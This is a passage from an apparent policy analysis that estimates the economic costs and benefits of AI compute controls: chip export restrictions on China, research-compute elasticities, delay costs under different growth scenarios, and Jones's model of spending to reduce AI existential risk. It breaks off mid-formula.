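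The fall in research that ITIF predicts is doubtful for Nvidia in particular. ITIF assumes that research stays a fixed share of revenue, but Nvidia reported that its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, while its operating expenses, which include research, were only 57 percent higher. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, twice the annual research cut that ITIF predicts for the whole American industry. Nvidia would therefore have little reason to cut research if it lost its Chinese customers, though a chipmaker with thinner profits might well do so.

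### Chips sold to someone else

The suppliers in the Federal Reserve study could not replace their Chinese customers, but for much of 2026 Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. If a factory is running at full capacity, each chip made for China means one fewer for another buyer, so banning the Chinese sale costs the seller little.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, tested this for the H200 in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It wrote the paper to inform rules that give American buyers priority. One of these, the January rule, was already in force and required exporters to certify that their sales would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

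IFP's estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. An H200 needs six stacks. Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same kind. If the supply of stacks is fixed, 100,000 H200s use up 600,000 stacks, which would have been enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so the compute given up is

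0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

times the compute that China receives.

IFP describes its displacement figures as maximums, because they assume that memory makers cannot expand output at all. Good evidence suggests this was nearly true in early 2026. All three major suppliers had sold out for the year, and one of them, Micron, said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips to serve American customers.

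Given the same ratio, whether Nvidia loses revenue depends on the price of a B200. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200, so 100,000 of them would bring in $2.7 billion. Nvidia would earn as much from 75,000 B200s at $36,000 each. If B200s sold for more than that, a ban on new H200s for China would increase Nvidia's revenue for as long as the shortage lasted.

The argument that exports deprive American customers of chips is much weaker for chips that already exist. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer models. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American customers at current prices. Some might have bought at a discount, since the price of renting an H200 was still rising.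 Still, a ban on exporting finished chips can leave them unsold, which wastes nearly their whole value.

Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 25 October seem to support the scarcity argument. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 20 percent more than in the previous quarter. But Nvidia was still shipping to China, and the total includes $2.4 billion of licensed sales there. Revenue excluding those sales grew by at least 18 percent.

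The outlook for the following quarter is a better test. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion with no sales of data-centre chips to China. That is a 12 percent increase in total, but because the quarter has an extra week, expected revenue per week rises by only about 4 percent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Nvidia therefore expects other customers to more than make up for China, though it expects much slower growth than before.

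If nobody else had wanted the chips, the halt would have cost Nvidia about $1.8 billion in profit a quarter, assuming that Chinese sales earned its average gross margin of 75 percent. The loss looks far larger when compared with a scenario in which there had been no controls since 2022. McGuire reports that China used to provide 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. To earn 20 percent of its revenue there in the October quarter, with other sales unchanged, Nvidia would have had to sell China about $28 billion of goods. It could not have done so in 2026 without much more memory and factory capacity.

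Capacity does grow, however. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, and by late November some rental markets showed signs of a surplus. If American companies had been able to sell freely to China for years, their suppliers would probably have built more plants to meet that demand. IFP's ratio is therefore usable for a control that lasts a few months during a shortage, but over five years, more of the lost Chinese sales would be a true loss to American companies.

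### The shortage in China

There are clear signs of a compute shortage in China but few figures for calculating the lost surplus. The start-up Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked compute, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek cut off free users’ long conversations, which take more compute, and that users noticed daily caps. These limits probably removed many low-value uses first, so the loss per chip-hour may have been modest.

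Developers also paid more for chips. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Part of such a price is a transfer from the buyer to the smuggler. The rest pays for the extra work of moving the chips and hiding their destination, which is a cost to society as well as to the buyer.

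It is harder to say how much of the shortage the American controls caused. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to new models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, to the November rule. But the article appeared a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days to apply for a licence. It also attributes the delays to American developers, who had begun to block distillation (training one model on another's answers), and any delay caused by blocked distillation is not a cost of restricting compute. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures.

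Beijing caused some of the shortage. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. IFP estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times as much compute as all the AI chips China could make in 2026. By that estimate, the chips in Hong Kong would provide more compute than two years of Chinese production at the 2026 rate.

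Running all year, the 600,000 chips would supply about 5.3 billion chip-hours. At the $4 an hour that cloud providers typically charged for an H200 at the end of 2025, those hours would be worth $21 billion, before subtracting the cost of power, buildings and staff. The true figure would be lower, because no data centre is busy all the time and so many extra chips would push the price down, but it is probably still larger than the charge Nvidia took on the H20. Before adding it to the cost of the American controls, an assessor would need to decide whether Beijing would have limited imports anyway. Beijing may have acted partly out of fear of another sudden American ban.

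China's AI industry has kept growing despite the shortage. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and compute services was nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the July to September quarter, 53 percent more than a year earlier. The cost of the shortage depends on how much more the industry would have grown with more chips, and one consultant quoted in the article saw a lot of "untapped demand" among Chinese businesses.

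### Costs to Southeast Asia

Countries that export controls do not target can also lose access to chips. In late November Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. It was unclear whether the halt would end once the companies had worked out how to comply.

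The rule requires a licence for these shipments but does not forbid them. Nvidia's halt went further than the rule required, much as suppliers in the Federal Reserve study dropped Chinese customers who were on no list. Sellers may stop serving a whole region when the penalty for a mistake is large and checking a customer is difficult. An estimate based only on the text of a rule will leave out this effect.

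*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Operators can send the chips to other countries but cannot move the buildings and power connections. Because the rule exempts many companies with American headquarters, US cloud providers may take over some of the lost business. That would reduce the loss to customers in the region but shift income from local operators to American ones.

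### Restricted chips that reached China anyway

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, compared with OpenAI's total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At 1.25 kilowatts each, about 1.2 million H100s would draw 1.5 gigawatts, though newer chips draw more power and perform much more computation.

The estimate rests partly on a gap between the number of chips that leave the factories and the number that appear in known data centres outside China. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind it, so outsiders cannot easily check the total. Public trade statistics provide some support. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the difference arises because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped first. The trade category also includes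 ordinary servers, which are legal to export. However, the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The statistics make large-scale leakage very likely, but they don't establish the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

Leakage of restricted chips into China affects nearly every estimate of what the controls cost. Chinese users lost less compute than the rules imply, and paid more for what they got. American sellers also lost less, because Nvidia was still paid for chips that reached China through buyers in other countries. Some of Nvidia's growth outside China therefore came from Chinese demand rather than from other customers replacing it. Leakage also reduces whatever security benefit the controls were meant to provide, so an assessment that assumes full compliance will overstate both the costs and the benefits.

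Chinese companies also rented advanced chips abroad, which was legal before November 2026. If the new rule stops these rentals and Nvidia keeps its shipments to Southeast Asia on hold, the next year of sales figures will show the cost of tight controls more clearly than the previous four years of figures did.

### Whether the controls build up a rival

Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips have a reason to buy Chinese ones. Brookings argues that the controls will therefore eventually weaken American leadership. The harder it is for China to buy chips, the more it will invest in making them, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, has the staff and money to respond. Huawei also sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so if its data-centre chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there would have a reason to buy everything from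 Huawei. Brookings favours letting American companies sell China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough chips for this to matter. His high scenario assumes that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the top public estimate, and that its output grows quickly from there:

| Year | Huawei's AI chips | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's total compute as a share of Nvidia's |
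|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5 percent |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4 percent |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2 percent |

In McGuire's projections, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. He expects the best American chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027, up from about five times in 2025. He also finds no sign of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owns and runs.

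The two sides disagree mainly about what holds Huawei back. If it is a lack of customers or investment, a ban on American chips helps Huawei. McGuire thinks it is a lack of chipmaking equipment. Separate American and allied controls on that equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for the A100, and more orders cannot fix that quickly. The cost of a chip control therefore depends on the equipment controls beside it. A government that restricted chips but not the equipment to make them would probably create a competitor much sooner.

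McGuire's forecast stops in 2027, but Brookings is concerned with a longer period, and there is some evidence that pressure leads to innovation. CEPA cites a study in which, between 2007 and 2019, American controls on technology with military uses led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality inventions. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. Alibaba has announced its own AI chip, the Zhenwu V900. Its capital spending rose 60 percent in a year, but American companies that face no such shortage have also greatly increased theirs.

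China's restrictions on H200 imports complicate both arguments. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But a year later China was restricting imports of the H200, a much better chip, while Chinese developers turned customers away. That looks more like a settled policy of building up domestic suppliers. It also weakens the case for the remedy Brookings proposes. If China limits imports even when the US allows the sale, relaxing the controls will win back fewer customers for American companies than ITIF's model implies, and Huawei will keep much of its protected market.

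## Estimating the cost of slower AI progress

The delay cost of a control is the length of time it holds back better AI, multiplied by the value of that time. Estimates of the value vary far more than estimates of the delay. Different assumptions about how AI will affect economic growth can change the result by a factor of more than a thousand.

### How research speed depends on compute

The *elasticity of research speed* is the percentage change in the pace of research when research compute changes by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. In Gan's model the pace is proportional to

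(research compute)^ε,

where ε is the elasticity, a number between 0 and 1. At Gan's illustrative value of one half, halving research compute multiplies the pace by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Research keeps 71 percent of its speed, and work that would have taken 12 months takes 17. One reason to expect a loss of less than half is that researchers can drop their least promising experiments first.

This calculation holds compute constant, but in Gan's scenario it doubles every six months. A company that loses half its research compute is then back at its old level six months later, and from then on it runs six months behind its original path. The resulting delay can never exceed six months, whatever the elasticity. A rule that slows the growth of compute has a different effect, because the gap keeps widening. With ε at one half, Gan's equations give these delays:

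| | Milestone due in 1 year | Milestone due in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute halves once, then doubles every 6 months as before | 3.3 months late | 5.4 months late |
| Research compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 2.0 months late | 16 months late |

A cap on the share of compute that goes to research resembles the first row, as long as the company's total compute keeps growing. Chip quotas and export controls are closer to the second row, so the delay they cause costs little at first and a lot later.

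*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also studies slower compute growth. It measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a system completes on half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a human. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper applies the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years if the system must succeed 80 percent of the time.

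The model treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research by doing researchers' work. If they do, the model probably overstates the delay.

Published values of ε are mostly judgements. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that algorithmic research proceeds at a speed proportional to

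labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

and considers exponents on compute from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, research with half the compute keeps between 81 and 62 percent of its speed. The same post attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If a rule halved the compute for experiments but let training runs keep growing, overall progress would continue at about 82 percent of its old speed. If training runs also stopped growing, the figure would be 49 percent.

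### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A company with less compute could hire more researchers, or use more AI systems as researchers, to design better experiments. How much this helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A company can largely make up for lost compute with labour if σ is well above 1, but extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments if σ is close to 0.

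Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A stronger shift gives a higher estimate of σ.

The first model counts research compute directly and gives σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, but companies kept paying for them. This model gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

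The difference matters most for severe controls. If compute and labour start out in balance and carry equal weight, research keeps the following share of its speed:

| | Half the compute | One tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cannot replace compute (σ = 0) | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Middle case (σ = 1, the same as ε = ½) | 71 percent | 32 percent |
| Labour replaces compute easily (σ = 2.58) | 73 percent | 46 percent |

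The data are too limited to show which row is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of research spending, which makes that ratio doubtful, at least for recent years. An error in the ratio would most distort the second model, which uses it to count experiments.

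More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that both inputs matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50 percent. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more, and have a higher delay cost, than METR's figure implies.

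### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for the experiments in each paper. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, although some of those needed many chips for a short time.

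Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion is less certain than the count itself. Published experiments leave out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute than the successes, and often leave out the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms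 cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design that saves 10 percent in a small run might give a fourfold improvement in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers under a tight compute cap could discover such a change and drop it because its benefit looks small in the runs they can do.

Barnett's method could also overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for different kinds of improvement.

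Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have barely affected research in 2019 could therefore seriously restrict it by 2028, though a cap of 1,000 chips would still affect few organisations outside AI research.

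### When better algorithms replace larger training runs

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that better training methods let models become more capable with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

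Part of the gain came after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

These figures give less reason to expect a training threshold to delay AI progress much. They are weak evidence about the effect of limiting research compute, because companies use compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on a growing supply of compute.

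The delay from a cap on the size of training runs follows from how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose a rule limits every run to 10²⁶ FLOP and some useful capability would need 10²⁷ today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, developers reach it under the cap after

ln 10 / ln a

years. Estimates of a vary a great deal:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay |
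|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), low end | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60-fold | 7 months |

The last two rows probably understate the delay. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, measured how fast developers matched capabilities that others had already reached. Those developers could copy methods and train on the stronger model's answers, but if everyone obeyed a cap, there would be no stronger model to learn from. The cap might also slow algorithmic improvement, for the reasons Davidson gives. An assessor should therefore start from the first two rows, remembering Epoch AI's warning that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change such estimates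 by nearly a factor of ten.

### What economists expect AI to add to growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic benefits. He assumes that AI can help with about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy, that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, and that it will cut the cost of each by about 14 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. With the extra investment that AI attracts, GDP rises by roughly 1 percent.

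Banks have been more optimistic. In a 2025 policy analysis for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Joshua Levine cites projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world GDP by 2 to 10 percent. In 2023, Goldman estimated a 7 percent increase over ten years, assuming that companies in most industries would adopt AI widely and that displaced workers would find other productive jobs.

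Both estimates treat AI as a tool that makes some existing work cheaper. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead consider AI that can replace human workers in nearly every task. An economy could then add AI workers as easily as it builds machines, and those workers would also produce new ideas. Growth could become about ten times faster, or roughly 30 percent a year. They find this plausible but do not think anyone should be confident of it, partly because regulation or shortages of physical inputs might prevent it.

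AI may also speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute would stop this kind of acceleration.

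Even if AI research accelerates in a self-sustaining way, economic growth may not be explosive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, from the broad ones that most businesses need. Narrow capabilities could improve very quickly while broad ones improved at an ordinary pace. Growth estimates also depend on how quickly organisations are assumed to adopt AI, and hospitals or law firms may take years to reorganise around a model that already exists.

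### The cost of a one-year delay

A low estimate is that AI raises American GDP by 1 percent over ten years, in ten equal steps. If GDP would otherwise stay at $34 trillion, the gain is $34 billion in the first year, $68 billion in the second, and $340 billion a year from the tenth year on.

If a control delays every step by one year, GDP is $34 billion lower in each of the first ten years than it would have been. There is no loss from the eleventh year on, because the delayed path has caught up. The total loss is $340 billion, equal to one year of the full gain.

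Economists give less weight to later losses. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss of $34 billion in year t counts as 34/1.03ᵗ today, so the delay costs

34/1.03 + 34/1.03² + … + 34/1.03¹⁰ ≈ $290 billion.

A high estimate assumes a gain of 10 percent after ten years, the top of the range that Levine cites, which makes every figure ten times as large. The explosive case assumes growth of 30 percent a year for ten years, after which it stops.

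| AI's effect on GDP | No discounting | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent after ten years | $0.34 trillion | $0.29 trillion | $0.24 trillion |
| 10 percent after ten years | $3.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years | $435 trillion | $350 trillion | $266 trillion |

At a 3 percent rate, the cost estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 1,200, while switching between 3 and 7 percent changes the estimate by less than a third.

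The last row exaggerates the loss in welfare. By the tenth year people would be almost fourteen times as rich, so an extra dollar would matter much less to them than it does now. A common adjustment gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in income. A year's delay lowers income by a factor of 1.3 throughout the decade, which under this adjustment counts as a loss of ln 1.3, or 26 percent of today's GDP, each year. Discounted at 3 percent, the total loss is about $76 trillion instead of $350 trillion. That is still more than two years of current output, so for anyone who thinks explosive growth is even 5 percent likely, it accounts for most of the expected cost of delay. Growth that fast would also bring much larger risks, which an assessment that counts its benefits has to include.

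GDP is an imperfect measure of surplus in the other two rows too. It overstates surplus because part of any rise in GDP pays for the extra buildings and machines needed to produce it. In Acemoglu's estimate, the gain in productivity, which is closer to surplus, is about two thirds of the gain in GDP. Using it would reduce the $290 billion to about $190 billion. But GDP also understates surplus because it leaves out most of the benefit people get from free AI tools.

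Most controls would delay AI progress by less than a year. In Gan's scenario, halving research compute made a milestone due in one year arrive 3.3 months late. If all of AI's economic benefits were delayed by that much, the cost would be about $80 billion on the low estimate and $800 billion on the high one. Larsen and Dean expect their proposed 15 percent cap on research compute to cause a delay of about a year.

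Gan adds a cost that growth estimates leave out. Once a company has finished developing its most advanced models, it can use its research compute to serve customers instead. Slower research delays this switch too. The extra cost is large if the chips can start serving customers immediately, but small if the company built them into facilities suited only to training.

### Benefits that do not wait for frontier models

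The calculation assumes that a control delays the whole benefit of AI, but a control on frontier research would delay only the part that needs models nobody has built yet. Acemoglu's estimate is based on tasks that the models of 2023 could help with, given suitable software. If AI's effect is as small as he expects, a limit on research that leaves existing models in use would cause hardly any of the $290 billion loss. The larger estimates depend more on future models.

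Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the two kinds of benefit arise. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the largest users of compute reach new levels of performance, so new capabilities appear with them first and spread later. A larger model would add almost nothing on tasks where performance is already near its maximum, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

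Much valuable AI in science and medicine needs little compute by current standards. AlphaFold 2 falls far below the compute thresholds in most proposed rules, and its predictions remain available whatever happens to later models. AI-supported mammography uses specialised software instead of a frontier model. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using it detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. A high enough threshold would not affect either use, but a chip quota might, because it raises the price of compute for everyone, including hospitals and laboratories.

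Other results have come only with very strong models. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, on which many other theorems in number theory depend. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Alpöge wrote that they had checked the argument formally and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has shown that a weaker model would have failed, but mathematicians had been using earlier models for several years without finding a proof.

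AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and improve computer programs. Whitfill and Wu mention that it found improvements that cut the training time of a large language model by 1 percent. It did worse on test problems when its developers ran it with only a small language model.

The economic value of such results is hard to estimate. A proof may have no commercial use for decades, and a 1 percent saving in training time is worth a lot to one company but little to anyone else. For a practical estimate, an assessor can list the main expected benefits and mark those that need a stronger model than any now available. If half the gain in the high estimate needed such a model, delaying frontier research by a year would cost about $1.45 trillion instead of $2.9 trillion.

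### Innovations that never appear

Any list of expected benefits leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best-case ones from happening. Levine applies the idea to AI. In the short run, a rule reduces companies' output and adds compliance costs. In the long run, it prevents new projects and products, which might include a life-saving treatment or an early warning of a natural disaster.

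People who would have gained from products that restrictions prevent do not know what they missed, so they cannot complain, while someone harmed by a new technology can go to a newspaper or a court. Officials therefore take more blame for permitting a harmful product than for blocking a useful one, and they tend to be too cautious, even without meaning to be. The loss also compounds for general-purpose technologies like electricity, because each invention makes others possible. An economist in 1900 who relied on electricity's known uses to estimate the cost of delaying it would have included lighting and trams but left out computers.

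This argument is especially strong for compute controls, which take effect before anyone knows what the compute would have produced. It is a good reason to treat an estimate of the cost of delay based on known uses as too low, but neither it nor Levine's evidence shows by how much. He points out that Europe's seven largest technology companies are together worth a twentieth as much as America's seven largest, and blames European regulation. But Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages, and his paper concerns state and local rules on AI products, not limits on compute.

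The bias towards visible losses can also work against safety rules. If a control prevents a catastrophe, the people it saves never learn of it either, while companies that lose sales because of it complain. An assessor who adds an allowance for unknown benefits should also consider one for unknown harms.

There is a further difference between preventing an invention and delaying it. Suppose a benefit continues forever once it arrives, and a control delays all of it by one year. The share of its present value that the delay destroys is

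r / (1 + r),

where r is the discount rate. At 3 percent the share is 2.9 percent. In the low estimate, AI's gains are worth about $10 trillion today if they last forever, and the year's delay destroys $290 billion of that. The other 97 percent still arrives. This covers unknown inventions as well as known ones, provided that someone makes them later. It fails if the control becomes permanent, or if the delay drives away the people and companies that would have done the work.

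Deaths are different, because a delayed treatment can't help patients who died waiting for it. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year means 10,000 more deaths, however long people use the drug afterwards. The same reasoning gives enormous totals when applied to every death that a superintelligent AI might prevent, and those totals matter in deciding how long a delay is justified.

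For an ordinary drug, an assessor needs to know how much a delay in AI delays treatment. A model might identify a promising compound three months late, but if the trial it needs starts only once a year, patients could get the drug a full year late or with no delay at all, depending on whether the compound misses a start date. The assessment should report lives lost to delay as a separate number, alongside the lives the control is meant to save.

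## Valuing the harm that a control prevents

The benefit of a compute control is the harm that would occur under the baseline but not with the control in place. For a possible catastrophe, an assessor needs to know how much the control lowers people's chance of dying and how much money that reduction is worth. Economists have a standard method for valuing the reduction, but establishing its size is much harder.

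### The value of a statistical life

US government agencies routinely put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, the reduction would prevent one death among them, and together they would pay $10 million for it. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. It does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

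Estimates of the value of a statistical life come mostly from choices people make about risk, such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs or the price they pay for smoke detectors. EPA recommends a central value of $7.4 million in 2006 prices, which its analysts update to the year of each study. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025.

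EPA rules typically reduce a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is just within the range the method was designed for. A 10 percent risk is far outside that range, and multiplying it by $10 million gives $1 million a person, more than most people could pay.

### How much spending the risk could justify

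The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In 2024, he had asked how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 is a single payment to protect perhaps 40 years of remaining life. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen, it comes to $5,000 to $10,000 a person each year.

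Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. People responded by cutting back their economic activity, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, or about $3,400 a person. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, so the response was worth its cost if it prevented about one death for every nine that occurred. This somewhat overstates the value of the response, because most victims were old and had fewer years left to lose. Jones also notes that nobody thinks 4 percent was the ideal amount.

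For AI, Jones models a society that spends a share x of its GDP on safety for T years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The chance that it happens is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and *a* measures how well spending works. The first dollars spent remove the most risk. Jones sets *a* by choosing a more intuitive number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

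| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share that spending could remove (φ) | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk is resolved (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn evenly from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent.

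Zero is the right amount when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1,

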